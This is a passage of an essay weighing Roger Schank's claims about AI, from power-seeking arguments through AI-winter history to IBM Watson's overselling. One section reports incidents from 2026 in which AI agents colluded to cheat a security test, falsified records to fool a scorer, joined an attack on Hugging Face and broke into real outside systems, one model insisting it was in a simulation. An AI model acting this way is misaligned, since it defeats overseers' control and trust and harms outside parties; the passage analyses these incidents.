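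Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the argument but doubts that it predicts much. He imagines an agent with randomly chosen final goals and asks which steps would probably serve them. Gaining power would, but it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Whether a machine gains more power from a bank account or a laboratory, for example, depends on its goals. The exception is an agent with a good chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. The argument therefore predicts little about a household robot choosing between ordinary options, and more about the kind of machine Bostrom was worried about.

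### What AI agents did in 2026

Two sets of incidents in 2026 bear on Schank's claims about motives and organizing. In the first, OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 AI agents from one another during a security test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents communicated and worked together to cheat on the test, and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during four sets of security exercises because they pursued their tasks recklessly.

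None of these agents needed anything in the human sense. Many of OpenAI's agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they mostly seem to have been trying to get a passing score. That goal was enough to lead them to act against the wishes of the people running the test, as one would expect from Omohundro's argument. But some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. This doesn't follow from the coffee argument, since a robot whose only goal is to make its own delivery has no reason to risk it to help another robot.

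Schank joked that nobody need worry about a robot servant "chatting up other robot servants and forming a union". He was right that nobody, including OpenAI, would try to build such an ability. The agents cooperated anyway, because the skills that make an agent useful for office work, such as writing messages and dividing up a job, also let it organize. "Union" is the wrong word, since they did not bargain for anything on their own behalf, but Schank's reason for ruling one out no longer holds.

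The Anthropic incidents also bear on Schank's claim that a machine that doesn't know what it is doing is not frightening. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in one despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. If the model was truly confused, its confusion made it more dangerous. Anthropic suspects that its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, which would be at least as worrying.

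Neither report describes agents trying to take over anything beyond the test and the systems that seemed useful for it. Anthropic found no cooperation between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify records of their own actions, but mainly to fool an automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the OpenAI inquiry that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of the model's own. The incidents also took place in tests that asked for hacking, so they are a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way in ordinary work. They are good evidence against Schank's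 reassurances, but give much weaker support to his opponents' worst fears.

### The servant Schank wanted

Besides taking orders and learning from its mistakes, Schank's household robot had to find its way around the house and avoid breaking things or being annoying. Some of this existed in a small way by 2015. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, had been selling robot vacuum cleaners since 2002, but they could not understand complaints about dinner.

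General-purpose home robots have come closer since then. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not seen in training, though not always at the first attempt. In October 2025 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid home robot. The company planned to have remote human operators guide Neo through chores it had not learned. When a *Wall Street Journal* columnist tried Neo that month, an operator controlled it throughout, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A robot servant that relies on a human operator does not meet Schank's standard.

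Schank expected the main obstacle to be "a deep understanding of human interaction". Language models have made this easier than he expected, since they can interpret "Robot, you overcooked that again" and suggest less time in the oven. It is harder to get a robot to handle the pan safely and cook the dish better the next week.

Schank's standard also includes more of the safety problem than he noticed. To avoid breaking things and annoying people, a robot has to know what its owners care about, including things they never thought to mention. Russell made this point in his own answer to Edge, arguing that domestic robots would need to share much of the human value system. He imagined a robot that watches its owner make coffee and learns that the owner values coffee, without coming to want any itself. Such a robot would have no needs, as Schank assumed, but its makers would still have to worry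 about whether it had learned its owner's values correctly.

### Regulation and civil rights

Schank also called it silly to regulate machines or give them civil rights, which are separate questions. Regulation doesn't require that a machine can think, and governments already regulate cars and medicines. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Civil rights depend much more on whether machines have experiences or interests, so Schank's claim that computers have no needs would matter here if it were true. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. In 2024 the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff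 Sebo and their colleagues argued that some AI systems had a realistic chance of being conscious in the near future, and that companies should prepare for it. Anthropic began a research program on the welfare of its models in 2025 and let some of them end abusive conversations. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, objected that year that developers should avoid building systems that seem conscious, because people would start campaigning for their rights. Long and Sebo were asking for research and precautions, which a government or company could support without giving machines civil rights.

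## Schank's warnings about overselling AI, from expert systems to IBM Watson

Schank's third claim is that overselling AI harms research. When companies and researchers promise too much, they disappoint their funders, who then stop paying for basic research as well as the products that fell short. The 2015 essay describes this as something that had already happened, but Schank first predicted it in the early 1980s, when AI was still attracting a lot of money.

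### The 1984 panel

In 1984 the main American AI conference held a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". Drew McDermott, a colleague of Schank's at Yale, opened it with a worst case. Within five years the military's self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan would give up its national computing project, every startup would go under, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this "AI winter", though he thought it unlikely. The encyclopedia entry *AI winter* credits the warning to Schank and Marvin Minsky, but in the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, McDermott introduces the term, and Minsky was not on the panel.

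Schank expected big business to cause trouble for AI. Xerox, Exxon, Texas Instruments and others had set up AI groups, but there were too few trained people to fill them, so many of the staff had only a slight connection with the field. Schank predicted that these groups would produce less than their companies expected. The companies' presidents would then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, far above the people who ran AI research, that they had spent millions and got nothing. AI might be perfectly capable of delivering, but more slowly than anyone had hoped, so companies could do this damage just by honestly expecting results too soon.

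Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" to this story, because the public had always believed that computers could do more than they could. By 2015 he took the press much more seriously, complaining in his Edge essay that the media were telling everyone to be afraid.

Schank also admitted to overselling AI himself. Ten years earlier, the researcher Eugene Charniak had warned him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, adding that he might not manage it in fifty. Schank leaves this out of the essay and blames expert systems.

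John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built one of the most successful expert systems, doubted that disappointment would cut off funding. He considered mistakes a customer might make, such as expecting every project to succeed or expecting a finished system never to be wrong. In each case, he thought the customer would end up better informed and keep going. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, expected government funding to hold up and probably grow. When someone in the audience reminded him that DARPA had cut back speech research in the 1970s after a five-year program came to be seen as a failure, Ohlander put the chances of that happening again at "nil".

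### Why the shells disappointed

In 1982, Schank ran an earlier panel in Pittsburgh on the coming AI winter. He recalled it in his 1991 paper, where he also explained what he thought had gone wrong with expert systems.

Investors wanted a product they could sell 100,000 times, but the expert-systems researchers knew how to build custom software, and a program built for one customer's problem was little help with the next customer's. The compromise was the shell, an expert system without the rules about a particular subject. For example, the developers of Mycin, a Stanford program that diagnosed blood infections, removed its medical rules and kept the part that did the reasoning, which they called Emycin. A buyer could then add rules about another subject.

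Schank thought this removed the wrong part. The "inference engine" left in a shell was a fairly simple program that checked which conclusions followed from the rules. The hard part was finding out what an expert knew and organizing it, which a programmer with a few weeks' training could not do. He also objected that experts learn from every case, while a set of rules stays the same. He did not reject the idea of a reusable tool, but he thought the shell companies "just put the wrong stuff in the shell" and that a shell should have come with knowledge of the customer's field.

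Senator (2026) supports Schank's main point in *Implications for AI Research*, writing that the shells failed as a business because acquiring knowledge was the major cost of an expert system, and customers wanted systems that already contained it. Schank's own company had the same difficulty when it supplied the knowledge itself. Its bank-message program, ATRANS, worked only because so much labor had gone into one narrow subject.

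### Whether overselling caused the winter

Drew McDermott's worst case mostly came true. In "How the AI Boom Went Bust," published in *Communications of the ACM*, the historian Thomas Haigh describes a slump that began in the late 1980s and lasted two decades. DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its money to high-performance computing.

Schank dates the AI winter to 1984, which is too early. At that year's panel, he reported that an official from the agency had just told him it had more money than researchers to spend it on. He complained then that the boom itself was hurting science because researchers could earn more by building products. In 1984 he had better evidence for that harm than for a loss of funding.

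Some writers give overselling most of the blame. Horowitz and Kahn, in *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence*, say that the Pentagon's ten-year, $1 billion program, begun in 1983, promised too much and failed, which put off later funders. Haigh agrees that there was a bubble of hype but adds other causes, including federal budget cuts and the work of maintaining expert systems. The computer maker DEC said that its systems saved more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining them, which few companies could afford. Senator points to hardware. Cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook the expensive AI computers that several companies sold, which would have hurt those companies even if they had advertised modestly.

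Broken promises don't always cause an AI winter, either. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any human job in much less than 25 years. By the 1970s the field was plainly not on course for that. Yet Haigh shows in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that membership of the main AI society almost tripled between 1973 and 1978, from 1,241 to 3,500. Many histories describe a first AI winter from 1974 to 1980, but a few famous laboratories may have suffered while the field as a whole grew.

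Schank's history is weakest on his own subject. He wrote in 2015 that when the money dried up, "real work on natural language processing died too." Grants did become harder to get, and attendance at AI conferences fell from 1986 until about 1999, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. But work on language continued, and some of the best was at IBM. Fred Jelinek's group there stopped writing linguistic knowledge into programs and instead trained statistical models on huge amounts of text, including 100 million words of legal documents from an antitrust case. By about 1992, the statistical approach had displaced handwritten rules in much of the field.

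So Schank's kind of language research declined because of a competing approach as well as a shortage of money. His other main idea, case-based reasoning, did well during the AI winter. It was a leading topic at the 1990 AI conference, partly because it seemed to avoid the faults of expert systems. By then Schank had his $30 million grant from Andersen Consulting.

### "Watson is a fraud"

A few years after Watson won on *Jeopardy!*, IBM began describing it as "cognitive." In *The Rise of Cognitive Business*, a post on IBM's blog, Hamm (2015) counted 28 "cognitive services" and called each a different mode of thinking. That autumn IBM ran a television advertisement in which Watson tells Bob Dylan that it reads 800 million pages a second and that his themes are that time passes and love fades.

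Schank replied on his blog in November, in *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* (2015). "I will say it clearly: Watson is a fraud," he wrote. He pointed out that Dylan was a protest singer whose songs about war and civil rights often don't mention either, so a program that counts words would miss what they were about. In his second example, someone who hears that a friend is buying a lot of sleeping pills would be alarmed at once, although nobody has mentioned suicide.

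The second example is better. Dylan wrote many songs about lost love, and "time passes" is a fair, if dull, summary of "The Times They Are a-Changin'", the song Schank used to refute it. Copywriters also wrote Watson's lines, so the advertisement shows what IBM wanted customers to believe but little about what Watson could do.

Schank objected mainly to how IBM advertised Watson. Right after calling Watson a fraud, he conceded that its word-crunching might be valuable to some people and said it was the ads that were fraudulent. He was angriest about two claims in *Adweek*'s report on the campaign. One was that systems such as Watson "understand, reason and learn". The other, from an IBM vice-president, was that customers could "outthink cancer". Schank answered that reasoning requires goals, plans, past experiences and some grasp of what other people believe, and that Watson had none of these.

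In January 2016, Schank went line by line through another advertisement, in which Watson offers a teacher a curriculum tailored to each child. He objected in *IBM is at it again; more lies about Watson and AI* (2016) that a good adviser would first have asked what problem she had. According to LA School Report, an IBM researcher, Satya Nitta, had set out to build a Watson tutor for any child with a laptop, but the project failed.

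Schank had a stake in the dispute. He had founded the company Cognitive Systems in 1981, published the book *The Cognitive Computer* in 1984 and spent decades promoting a rival approach. He complained that IBM seemed to like his words but had not read his work. When IBM advertised "Cognitive Cooking", he wrote that he was "sure" it was worse than CHEF, a recipe program by one of his students in the 1980s, but he gave no recipes from either. None of this makes him wrong about the advertisements, which anyone could check against the product.

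### How hype was supposed to do its damage in 2016

Schank wrote two more posts in May 2016, and each adds to his 1984 account of how hype can harm research. In *Is IBM trying to kill off AI research*, he argues that IBM's boasts could do harm even if nobody was disappointed. Someone with a new idea about how to represent medical knowledge might hear that IBM had already solved "Cognitive Health", decide it was pointless to compete, and work on something else. Schank names nobody who did this, and rivals were at least as likely to conclude that they could make money in the field.

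The other post is about a chatbot that Ashok Goel, a professor at Georgia Tech, used as a teaching assistant to answer some of the students' questions in an online course. National newspapers reported it as a breakthrough. Schank blamed the newspapers rather than Goel, who he thought was "just playing around". In his view, the newspapers were persuading the public, and would eventually persuade investors, that a program much like the chatbots of the 1960s was real AI. Investors would then put their money into "superficial programs" and none into the problems he cared about.

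This partly explains why he changed his mind about the press. In 1984 he separated what the public read in *Time* from what company presidents believed. His later view is more realistic, because company presidents read newspapers too.

He had also given a simpler explanation for the lack of money in IEET's *Why Tech Giants Are Not Pursuing "Intelligent" AI* in September 2015. He said companies like Google had not found humanlike AI economically viable and preferred advertising and self-driving cars. If that is right, honest advertising from IBM would not have brought the money back.

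### The replies

IBM does not seem to have answered Schank directly, but it had explained what it meant by "cognitive". IBM's *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing* says such systems should be judged by practical results, like return on investment and curing diseases, not by how well they mimic people. Rob High, Watson's chief technology officer, also said that cognitive computing "is not a replication of the human mind", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *IBM*. This reasonably answers Schank's complaint about "cognitive", which he took to refer to human thinking. But it doesn't justify using "understand", which most viewers would have taken in its ordinary sense.

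The economist Gary Smith, a friend of Schank's, endorsed the charge in a 2019 podcast transcribed in Mind Matters' *Why an AI pioneer thinks Watson is a "fraud"*. He added that Watson had won at *Jeopardy!* partly by pressing the buzzer faster than people could. Smith went further than Schank by saying that computers in general do not know what any word means. As evidence, he cited their scores of about 50% on questions about what "it" refers to, but language models scored far higher that year.

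Schank reissued the post in February 2021, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that IBM was retreating from Watson in health care. In March, an article called "Loose Lips Sink AI Ships" offered a reply of sorts. It opened by denying that cognitive computing was an IBM fraud, according to Arnold (2021), in *AI Suffers the Slings and Arrow of Outrageous Marketing*. Arnold does not name the critic it was answering, but Schank had attacked the marketing claim in dispute, that Watson can "outthink human brains" where there is too much data. The article cited Covid research and faster computers in defense of AI, but conceded that neural networks are clever and not intelligent, which is close to what Schank had been saying. Arnold was not impressed and noted that the article did not mention a particular hospital in Houston.

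"Fraud" was probably too strong a word, although regulators do now punish some exaggeration about AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers over claims about their AI that they could not substantiate. Fortune (2026) counts 51 securities class actions related to AI in five years, most of them alleging that a company had overstated what its AI could do. Those cases depend on specific statements to investors. It would be much harder to prove that "understand" is false, and "outthink cancer" is a slogan, though one about curing disease, which was IBM's own test.

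### What became of Watson

The Houston hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center, paid IBM $39.2 million for a system to advise on cancer treatment, then put the project on hold and looked for other bidders. An IBM spokesperson still called the project a success as research and development, according to DataRobot's *Is Watson IBM's Mainframe Moment?* A University of Texas audit put the total cost at about $62 million. The auditors mainly criticized how the hospital had handled the contracts and took no position on whether the system worked.

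Watson for Oncology, a separate product, recommended treatments to hospitals around the world. In 2017 the health news site STAT investigated it and concluded that it was "nowhere close" to the revolution IBM had advertised, as Science-Based Medicine recounts. In leaked IBM documents, a Florida doctor said, "We can't use it for most cases," according to net.wars' *Think horses, not zebras* (2018). STAT also found that doctors at one New York hospital had trained the system, partly on invented patients. Despite the talk of reading millions of pages, Watson for Oncology depended on a few experts for its judgment, much as an expert system would have.

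In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying companies to build the business.

Overselling was one of three reasons for the failure listed in a case study from the business school INSEAD. The others were that people expected more than the technology could do outside the laboratory and that IBM did not win the cooperation of doctors. A marketing executive told MM+M that health records were also a mess, with many still on paper. Better advertising would not have fixed the records, but IBM might have learned about the problem before promising to beat cancer if it had been more modest.

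Watson did better at more routine work. One of its popular products was an assistant that answers customers' inquiries. In 2021 IBM claimed 40,000 customers and 140 million uses a month, according to Slashdot's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021).

### The winter that did not come

Schank ended his November 2015 post by predicting that "AI winter is coming soon." He was right about Watson but wrong to expect a downturn across the field. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Two months later Schank wrote that the idea that AI was progressing was "patently absurd".

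In September 2021 Fortune ran an article by Vanian headlined "A.I. avoids a long, cold winter". ChatGPT came out the next year. Corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024, according to figures that Senator takes from Stanford's AI Index. That is about 250 times the roughly $1 billion that went into expert systems in 1985, before adjusting for inflation. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. That November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, that an AI system had settled a long-open problem in quantum computing partly named after him.

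The last step in Schank's chain of events did not happen. IBM promised too much and disappointed its customers, but they gave up on Watson rather than on AI, roughly as John McDermott had expected in 1984. It helped that other companies had a different technology that worked. More recent disappointments have not stopped the funding either. Senator cites a finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilot projects were failing, at a time when investment was higher than ever.

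Schank could have answered that the boom was all in out-computing, and that funding for research on copying humans never came back. That may be true, but the winter for his kind of research had already lasted thirty years, which does not fit his warning that one was "coming soon".

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5% on November 5, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, and Reuters attributed the fall partly to doubts that AI spending would pay off. The financial site 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that the PHLX index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value in two months. Falling share prices could lead to an AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest. Schank's laboratory relied largely on government grants, and he expected complaints to the Defense Department to cause it trouble. Companies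 now pay for most of the largest AI experiments, so if investors stay away for long, research could suffer much sooner than it did in the 1980s.
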